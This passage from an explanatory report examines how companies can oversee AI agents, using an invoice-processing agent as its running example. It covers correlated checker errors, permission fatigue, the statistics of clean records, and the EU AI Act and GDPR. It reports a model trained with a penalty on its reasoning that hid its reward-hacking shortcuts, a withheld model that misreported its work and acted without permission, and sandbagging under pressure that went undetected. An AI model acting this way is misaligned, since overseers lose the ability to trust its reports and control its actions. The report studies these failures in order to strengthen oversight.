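If two checkers each miss 10% of problems and their misses are independent, the correlation between their misses (ρ) is zero and 1% of problems get past both. If ρ is 0.36, 4.2% get past both. Choosing a less similar second model, which lowers ρ to 0.26, reduces this to 3.3%. Halving both miss rates instead, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces it to 2.0%, so making the checkers more accurate can help more than making them less similar.

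The two correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The researchers had 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, judge true and false claims. They read the models' judgements from both their internal activity and their answers. With one method of reading that activity, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. When the researchers used the models' answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

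A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their mistakes were independent. Better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of AI judge and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors.

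These studies tested models on claims and written answers, so the rates may differ for agents' actions. Still, a company would probably gain more from a check that uses other evidence. For example, if a simple program compares a new account number with the one in the signed contract, a persuasive email can't change the result.

### Actions that look fine on their own

An accurate judgement of each action may not keep a whole task safe. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested both the judgement of single actions and the safety of whole tasks, using agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In the single-action test, each checker received the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labelled the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The best of four checkers, which used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the human label for 79.9%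 of 324 actions, but for only 50% of 58 actions from tasks with an added hazard.

The whole-task test used 45 of these hazardous tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also held other history. Deleting everything would do what the user asked but also destroy records she wanted to keep. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete the original version of every task.

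| Outcome | Without a checker | With the best checker |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with harm | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | 0 | 2 |

The checker turned one harmful run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. It prevented harm in two of 17 cases, or 12%, about as poor as the human testers' record in Anthropic's trial. The test is small, its hazards were deliberately tempting, and the models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. But it suggests that 89% is a poor guide to how well a checker will do when a harmful action looks like progress on the task.

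A checker that reviews one action at a time can also miss harm that adds up over many actions, such as a hundred $900 payments. Giving it the whole record may not fix this, since the monitors in AgentMonBench did worse on longer sessions.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

A model often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a monitor that reads this text may catch a bad plan even when the agent's actions look harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless withhold this reasoning from their permission checkers. Anthropic found that its checker caught fewer overreaching actions when it also received the agent's messages and the results of its actions, possibly because the agent's descriptions influenced the checker. Anthropic considers monitoring of reasoning a useful addition to a checker that looks only at actions.

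Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative, as Google found by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without properly doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any product.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a model trained with a penalty on its reasoning. During training, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused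 the change.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of shortcuts and concluded that the model was improving. Google cites this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. That policy should keep the reasoning more useful, but the model's reasoning already omitted one shortcut in nine when the training began.

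### Who checks the checker?

Developers test their own checkers, but a company that uses one does different work and may change the settings. By default, Anthropic's checker trusts only the current folder and the project's own code repositories, and users can extend that trust to other systems. So the company should run its own tests in a copy of its systems that can't reach the bank. It could submit 50 of the harmful actions it fears most, such as payments to accounts that aren't on file. Even if the checker blocks all 50, its true miss rate could be as high as about 6%.

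The company should also submit each case to the checker several times. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe how the coding company Cursor looks for cases where its checker changes its answer. If the checker allows the same action six times and blocks it four times, the rules are usually unclear. Reading a random sample of allowed actions is less efficient, because few of them will be harmful.

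Gorbett and colleagues offer a test that works without knowing the right answers. Two checkers each judge a claim and its opposite, for example that an account belongs to the supplier and that it doesn't. If both checkers accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. In the comparison where up to 37% of jointly accepted claims were false, the test proved that at least 11% were. It can't detect the error when checkers consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a good result is only weak reassurance.

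It is less clear who should be responsible when the checker wrongly allows an action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published about its customers, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." When he works on production infrastructure, he leaves auto mode and verifies each action himself. Engineers at two other companies in the article don't let auto mode send messages to other people on their behalf.

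Kunsman's view makes sense for someone who understands the risks and chooses when to use the checker. It is harder to apply to someone who got the checker by default and never saw the harmful action. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, that person lacked the knowledge needed for moral responsibility. Baum and colleagues would hold the provider accountable when an agent breaks clear rules, and the same reasoning seems to apply when the provider's checker fails to enforce them. But Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their checkers can't guarantee safety, so a company that relies on one for high-stakes actions is accountable for that decision.

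The company can at least decide which actions the checker may approve. According to *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, no mode automatically approves a tool when an explicit rule requires a person's approval. A similar rule for the invoice agent could send every change of bank details to Jonas and let the checker approve the filing.

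## When may an agent be supervised less?

If Jonas has checked every change of bank details for a year and found nothing wrong, his company may ask whether he still needs to. Good evidence can justify checking less, but people also check less when they tire of answering requests. Either way, the agent does more by itself and the company hears of no failures, so it can't easily tell whether there were none or nobody was looking for them.

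### Permissions that stop the questions

Claude Code users can write standing permissions that let the agent take certain actions without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one by June 2026 for shell commands, which are typed instructions that run programs and change files. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

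Many of these permissions were very broad. Five percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent, because a Python program can also delete a folder or upload a file. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a standing permission. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a permission gave Claude almost unlimited access; in the second, about half did.

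Anthropic sees the same pattern here as in the 97% approval rate, which it takes as a sign that reviewing has become a habit. Before Gusto adopted auto mode, approval fatigue was pushing its engineers to skip the checks entirely. Some users surely had better reasons, such as running the agent in a sealed copy of their system where it can't do much harm, and the figures don't separate them from users who were tired of reviewing. But a developer who gives an agent standing permission to run Python after approving fifty harmless scripts has evidence only about harmless scripts, and the permission also covers a script that empties a database.

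Supervision can fall without anyone changing a setting. Hsu and colleagues point out that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy allows. They would check for this by measuring how long reviewers take to approve requests, how often they edit or reject them, and whether they notice wrong ones that the company has planted. A company should run these checks before it treats a year of approvals as evidence that the agent has behaved well.

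### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

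Anthropic suggests that experienced users actively monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. Data from Anthropic's own staff offer some evidence that less intervention can go with better work. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The other reading is that interruptions replaced refusals. A user who approves each action can stop Claude by refusing. Once she turns approvals off, she can stop it only by interrupting, so she may interrupt more often even if she pays less attention. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some may simply have changed a default they never liked.

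In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they correct Claude or add context in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed correction or context. Anthropic could test whether users catch mistakes by planting some in sessions that run without approvals. Its trial with paid testers planted them only in approval requests.

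Even if the first reading is right, it may not apply outside software. Programmers can test code before they release it, while a clerk may need to redo much of the agent's work to check an invoice. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the simplest actions on its public API, the service other companies use to build agents, but in only 67% of the most complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when a task is complex, but complex tasks aren't necessarily safe.

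### How long a clean record has to be

A company that wants to reduce supervision on evidence can start by counting failures. If an agent fails independently on a share p of its actions, the chance of n actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

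p ≈ 3/n

This 95% limit, applied earlier to error-free payments, is called the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents' reliability, uses the rule to plan its tests. Showing that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs takes a few hundred runs without damage.

The stakes determine how low the failure rate has to be. If the company can tolerate an expected loss of e per action, and a failure costs L, then the failure rate must be at most e/L. The clean record it needs is therefore

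n ≈ 3L/e

The table uses a tolerable loss of $1 per action and an agent that takes 1,000 actions a month.

| Cost of a failure | Clean actions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3,000 | 3 months |
| $10,000 | 30,000 | 2.5 years |
| $100,000 | 300,000 | 25 years |
| $1,000,000 | 3 million | 250 years |

Experience can justify less supervision where mistakes do little harm, but it accumulates far too slowly where they do serious harm. A wrong change of bank details costs €40,000 on average, and the invoice agent makes 20 changes a month. Even if the company tolerated an expected loss of €20 per change, it would need 6,000 changes without an error before it could reduce supervision. That would take 25 years, so Jonas should keep phoning suppliers.

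Lowering the stakes also shortens the trial. If the company sent only €500 to any new account until the supplier confirmed that it had arrived, a wrong change would cost about €500. The company would then need 75 clean changes, which would take just under four months.

The trial can continue after a failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests systems trained by trial and error, gives an exact bound for records that include failures. One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so an agent whose failures cost $1,000 would need about 4,700 actions instead of 3,000. But the company should choose the length of the trial in advance. If it plans for 3,000 actions and extends the trial to 4,700 whenever the agent fails, an agent that fails once in 1,000 actions has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. Further extensions would increase that chance.

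The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers notice failures at that rate, 3,000 actions with no reported failures show only that the failure rate is below about 0.74%, roughly seven times the 0.1% limit the calculation gave. Tired reviewers therefore make an agent's record look better, and a company may then use that record to argue for even less reviewing.

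The record is also weaker evidence if failures come in groups. If 3,000 payments went to 100 suppliers, and the agent's mistakes depend mostly on each supplier's invoice layout, the record may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. The limit would then be about 3%. A developer could reach 3 million actions much sooner than any one company by pooling many customers' records, but only if the customers do similar work and report their failures.

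### Why the record may not carry over

A clean record is evidence about only one version of an agent, doing one kind of work with one set of tools, and another version can behave differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor.

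Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) gave the reasons in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The new model was better at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less consistently honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

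An agent that works unsupervised has to stay within its task and report honestly, because people will rely on its reports afterwards. OpenAI found before release that an update had made GPT-6 Astra worse at both. If the update had been released, a company that had relaxed its checks because of Astra's good record, and that accepted updates automatically, would have given the worse model the same freedom. That OpenAI caught the regression counts in favour of developers' own testing, but customers can't assume that every developer will catch every regression, especially one that affects only their kind of work.

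Frequent updates make a long record almost impossible to build. An agent whose failures cost $10,000 needs two and a half years of payments without a failure, and OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, a month or so after GPT-6 Astra. The company using the agent can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on old invoices in a copy of its systems, which might take a few hours. This would show where the new version decides familiar cases differently, but not how it handles situations missing from the old invoices.

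New tools create a similar gap. If the agent could only draft emails during the trial, its record contains no evidence about what it does when it can send them.

Rare situations are a problem even if nothing changes. Suppose one invoice in 5,000 is fraudulent, and the agent pays every one of them. There is a 55% chance that 3,000 invoices include no fraud, so the agent would probably have a clean record. Its true failure rate is 0.02%, well below the 0.1% limit. But if each fraudulent payment costs $40,000, the expected loss is $8 per invoice, eight times what the company was willing to tolerate. The company should therefore test rare and costly cases separately. If the agent refused all 60 of 60 different fraudulent test invoices, the company could be 95% confident that it would pay fewer than about 5% of similar ones.

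An agent can also behave differently in tests than in real use because it recognises that it is being tested. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that this "evaluation awareness" limits what its alignment tests show. OpenAI also found that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This isn't evidence that the model does so unprompted. A trial on real work avoids part of the problem, but an agent that can tell whether a person approves its actions might still behave differently once that approval step is removed.

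### How an agent could earn autonomy

More than 100 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society contributed to an agreement on safety priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They advise relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, instead of giving it autonomy by default. Developers would use data on the agent's performance, the companies using it would decide when to expand or restrict its freedom, and outside evaluators would test it in realistic conditions. This is sensible, but a company still has to decide how much reliability is enough, which depends on the stakes.

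In the safest trial, the agent only recommends. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sorts agents into five levels: those that can only observe, those that recommend, those that act after approval, those that act alone within limits, and those that can also delegate. A company could move one type of action through these levels at a time. In the recommending stage, the clerk should decide each case before she sees the agent's answer, so that it doesn't sway her. Comparing 3,000 invoices this way would take her about 250 hours at five minutes each. She would spend at least that long without an agent, but the company saves nothing during the trial.

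*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a system of agents for running scientific computations, applies this to a working product. Its agents can already read data and edit files in the user's own folders without approval, but they need approval to write elsewhere or to submit a computation. The developers might later let agents resubmit a failed computation after repairing it, but only with evidence that the agents can do this reliably without human correction. The developers keep records of failures and user feedback to provide that evidence. A record of successful repairs would overstate the agents' reliability if people had corrected some of those repairs.

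*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers should choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, since even a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user at every step. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. This report adds the examples with the invoice agent.

| Level | User's role | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Directs the work, with help on request | Reads out figures when the clerk asks |
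| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | Matches orders while the clerk handles disputes |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Asks which suppliers to pay first when cash is short |
| 4. Approver | Responds only to obstacles and specified risks | Asks before changing bank details |
| 5. Observer | Can only watch or use an emergency off switch | Pays everything while the clerk reads the log |

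Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, with evidence that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests and issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover only the tested model, tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them, though a minor update might need only a quick review.

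To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues would first have it work alone. If its success rate fell short of a target, a person would start approving and rejecting its actions, then give advice, and so on until it reached the target. An agent that reached the target alone would be at level five. This measures how much help the agent needs but not how bad its failures are. An agent that completes 95% of tasks alone might reach the target even if failing the other 5% would ruin the company, so the target has to depend on the stakes.

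A certificate also can't guarantee that the user will supervise the agent carefully. Feng and colleagues note that if a level-four agent can do something dangerous after one simple approval, it is about as risky as a level-five agent that can do the same thing without approval. They also worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's code without running it, which takes fewer resources, but the code can't show whether the user is paying attention.

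Before people check an agent less, other safeguards have to replace their checks. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for such safeguards in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described how agents use tools, and 37 clearly described activity records. But only six clearly showed where a checkpoint could stop the agent, four described independent checks of its work, two explained how to recover from a mistake, and one described a way for affected people to challenge an action. The companies behind these agents may have controls that they don't publish, but a company using an agent should still ask for these safeguards, because a detailed log does little to help a supplier whose payment went to someone else.

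### When to restore closer supervision

Some changes should automatically end an agent's permission to act with less supervision. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) ties each approval to the rules, software, inputs and outputs that the reviewer examined, so approval of one version doesn't cover the next. Standing permissions could likewise lapse whenever the model or its tools change. Under the paper's scheme, an action that requires review also stays pending if nobody is available to review it.

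After an update, the company could go back to checking every payment for a while. The invoice agent takes six working days to process 300 payments. If the new version fails on 1% of payments, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in the first 300. If it fails on 0.1%, the chance is only 26%. A short return to full checking can therefore reveal a large regression but would probably miss a small one.

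Closer supervision should also return in these cases:

- The agent conceals or misreports something it did, even if no harm resulted.
- The stakes rise, for example because the company starts paying much larger invoices.
- The agent's behaviour changes, with more corrections or unusual payments.
- The people who inspect its work stop doing so, or miss the mistakes the company plants.

The right response to a failure depends on its cause. One ordinary mistake in 30,000 payments raises the plausible failure rate from 0.01% to about 0.016%, which may justify only a longer trial. But if a new kind of fraud got through, most of the old record is irrelevant because it contains no such cases. The company should then immediately require approval for that type of payment, before investigating. Software can apply some restrictions automatically. Amazon Web Services, for example, recommends that systems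 reduce an agent's autonomy when they detect a security problem.

A person must also be ready to take over from the agent. Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how quickly someone responds to an agent's request for help, how long that person needs to take control competently, and what the agent does in the meantime. If Jonas hasn't phoned a supplier for a year, he may no longer know whom to call, so he should keep handling a few changes while the agent does the rest.

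## What do laws and official rules require?

The invoice agent can send €15,000 to a stranger, but the EU's main rule on human oversight of AI probably doesn't apply to it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its field of use, such as hiring, education or policing. Nannini and colleagues list data protection law as the main concern for an agent that processes invoices, unless it also assesses creditworthiness or gives investment advice. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can't spend money. The Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, and mostly leaves companies to protect their own money.

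### What Article 14 says

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The purpose of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

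The third paragraph requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ...". The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The Act gives no formula for matching oversight to these factors, and autonomy is an awkward one to use because greater autonomy makes oversight both more necessary and harder.

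The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples are for an agent that screens job applicants.

| Point | The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it misreads unusual careers, and notice if it suddenly rejects twice as many people |
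| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a high ranking can make a weak application look strong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 70 is a percentage or a rank |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Put a rejected applicant back on the list |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt it before it sends more rejections |

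Point (b) asks for little. Someone can know about automation bias and still not notice it in her own work.

The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person misses 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false matches get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.36, like those of the similar AI models described earlier, almost 10% do. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it considers the rule disproportionate. This exception is large because these authorities have some of the strongest reasons to use the technology.

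### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if there is reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

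Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the provider has to specify oversight measures, but nothing clearly obliges the deployer to carry them out. That seems too pessimistic. Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to its instructions, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's measures, which implies that the deployer will implement them. Their complaint that the duties are vague is more convincing. For example, a company could appoint a trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the agent, then give her 900 rejections to review in an afternoon.

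The 2026 amendments also weakened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, and don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

### When the duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't change the wording of either article.

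| System | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its field, such as hiring, education or credit | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| Already on the market before these dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Intended for public authorities and already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

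The exception for older systems is generous. If a provider has sold even one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An agent launched in November 2027 could avoid Article 14 for years. But agents change often, and it is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change in design. If it doesn't, a screening agent could change almost completely without losing its exemption.

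### Why agents fit badly

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act has no separate category for agents but its general definitions cover them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

A general agent can move in and out of high-risk work, summarising market reports one day and ranking job applicants the next. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, including the human oversight requirements in Article 14. A manager who asks a general agent to rank CVs may therefore make her employer legally responsible for the design of a system it didn't build.

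The original provider must then share its documentation and the failures it knows about, and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the manager's company would have to satisfy Article 14 with very little information about how the agent works.

Gardhouse and colleagues say that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Many general agents would therefore fall under Article 14's oversight requirements even while summarising market reports, although oversight of such tasks could be light.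 Classification may remain difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study, done before legislators settled the final text, in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

The other difficulty is that Article 14 assumes a person will at times be able to understand what the system is doing and step in. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this naive for agents that work faster than people can follow. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has anticipated what should trigger it. There may also be no safe state to return to. For example, a screening agent that has emailed 400 rejections can't unsend them. Providers may also know too little about the model in their product to explain its behaviour to an overseer.

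Nannini and colleagues add that training by trial and error might teach an agent to evade oversight. They also worry about agents whose behaviour drifts after release, because a large enough change legally counts as a modification that requires a new assessment. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace this drift. They advise starting with a full inventory of the agent's outside actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects.

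These criticisms are strongest where Article 14 requires the overseer to understand and interpret the agent, since nobody can follow thousands of steps as they happen. The duty to make sure people can stop the agent is easier to meet. For example, if the screening agent's rejections wait in an outbox for two days, stopping it on the first day leaves everything in a safe state.

### Can oversight set in advance satisfy Article 14?

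Baum and colleagues think it can help to. They link their approach's requirements for an agent to the points of the fourth paragraph. If the supervisor can inspect the agent's record against her rules, she can monitor it (a). If the rules contain reasons, she can interpret what it did (c). If she can change the rules, and the software hands control back to her under conditions she has set, she can override or stop it (d and e). They link no requirement to point (b), on automation bias, although a supervisor who reads an agent's account of its own work could easily be swayed by it.

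Article 14 requires oversight while the system is in use, so writing rules beforehand may not count. Baum and colleagues reply that each use of an agent includes the instructions at the start and the inspection at the end, so a person who does both is overseeing it in use. This is plausible for a supervisor who revises her rules every week, but much less plausible for rules that nobody has read since they were written.

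Their reading also fits the requirement that oversight be effective, since a law with that requirement can hardly demand approval of each step if such approval doesn't work. But Baum and colleagues leave open whether a company that writes detailed rules for an agent modifies the agent enough to become its provider, and no court has ruled on any of this.

### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so companies need to consider human review before December 2027. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention,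 give their side and contest the decision.

The AI Act requires human involvement, while Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to a decision if a human is involved in making it. The GDPR rule therefore gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities said that a token review doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

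The EU Court of Justice made this harder to get around in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a person's credit score, and a bank then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

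For agents, the ruling means that the legally important decision may come several steps before the one a person approves. If recruiters nearly always follow an agent's ranking, the ranking may count as the decision. But the court didn't say what rate of agreement would be enough, and a high rate alone can't show that the ranking is the decision, because a careful recruiter will also usually agree with a good ranking.

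The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act lets companies make such decisions more freely than EU law does, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. This moves much of the human review to after the decision and limits it to people who ask. In the Cigna case, the company expected about 5% of patients to appeal.

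The UK regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, requires reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation and to have real influence over the result. Their decisions may count as solely automated if they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as Ben Green wanted.

### Rules written for agents

Governments have also begun to publish documents specifically about agents, but most are not legally binding. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) compare rules in the US, China, Singapore and the EU, and write that governance mechanisms for agents are "only just beginning to emerge". They find ten shared principles, including narrow permissions, the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight, but some of the principles have much weaker evidence and tools behind them than others.

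Singapore's 2026 framework is voluntary. It is the most specific about when a person should approve an action, and names the four situations described earlier. No certificate exists for following it, so a company would have to show compliance through its own records of what it sent for approval and why.

China's May 2026 opinions on agents set policy for government bodies. Such opinions guide later rules and standards but don't set penalties for companies. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works out technical details, and its recommended standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. A company could show through testing that it meets a standard, which is easier than showing that it follows a policy. For decisions about individuals, China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law is binding. It lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision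 that significantly affects them, and refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from five countries issued guidance on agentic AI. This guidance is also advisory, and a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. After a security breach, though, a court or an insurer might well ask why the company didn't follow it, so a company that departs from the guidance would be wise to record its reasons.

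In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on standards for agents in early 2026, but its standards are voluntary for private companies. Federal agencies must follow a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, which requires human oversight and a way to appeal when AI is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also document an impact assessment for such systems, though their chief AI officers can waive individual requirements. The memorandum applies to AI in general, so these requirements cover an agent that decides on benefits but not one that books meeting rooms.

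### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a company in the EU receives 1,000 applications for ten jobs. Its agent reads them, shortlists 100 people and drafts rejections for the other 900.

Under the AI Act, this agent is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive fields, includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but never those that profile people, as this one does, so adding a human reviewer doesn't take the agent out of the high-risk category. The seller is the provider if the company bought a product made for recruitment, but the company may itself be the provider if it asked a general-purpose agent to do the job.

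From December 2027, unless the system is exempt because of its age, the company must keep the system's logs and assign a competent recruiter to oversee it. The company must also tell applicants that it uses the system, and inform its workers and their representatives if the system affects them. Rejected applicants can ask for an explanation of the agent's role if the decision significantly affects them. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that private employers don't have to carry out the Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights, although data protection law will normally require its own assessment.

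Deciding how the recruiter should divide her time is harder. Reviewing all 900 rejections at five minutes each would take her 75 hours. She could instead review the 100 closest to the cut-off and a random 100 of the rest, which would take about 17 hours. That seems a sensible way to match oversight to risk under Article 14. But nobody would review the other 700 rejections, so they would be solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

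The company would then need one of the exceptions. Consent is doubtful, because applicants can hardly refuse. The 2018 guidelines accept that automated sifting may be necessary for a contract when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but 1,000 is far fewer. The safest course is probably to have a person look at every rejection and use the agent to find the relevant parts of each application, so that each review takes one minute instead of five. The reviewer would still need 15 hours, and would have to check that the agent hadn't left out an applicant's best qualifications.

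Reading every application still wouldn't reveal some kinds of discrimination. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the agent shortlists 60 men and 40 women. If it treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Each of the 460 rejections sent to women might look reasonable on its own, so the company also needs to compare the totals for men and women.

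### What could a regulator measure?

Regulators can most easily check whether a reviewer exists. For example, the Act's logging rule for remote biometric identification requires a record of who verified each match, but not of how long they took or what they looked at. Providers of hiring systems normally assess their own compliance, so they need no outside approval before sale.

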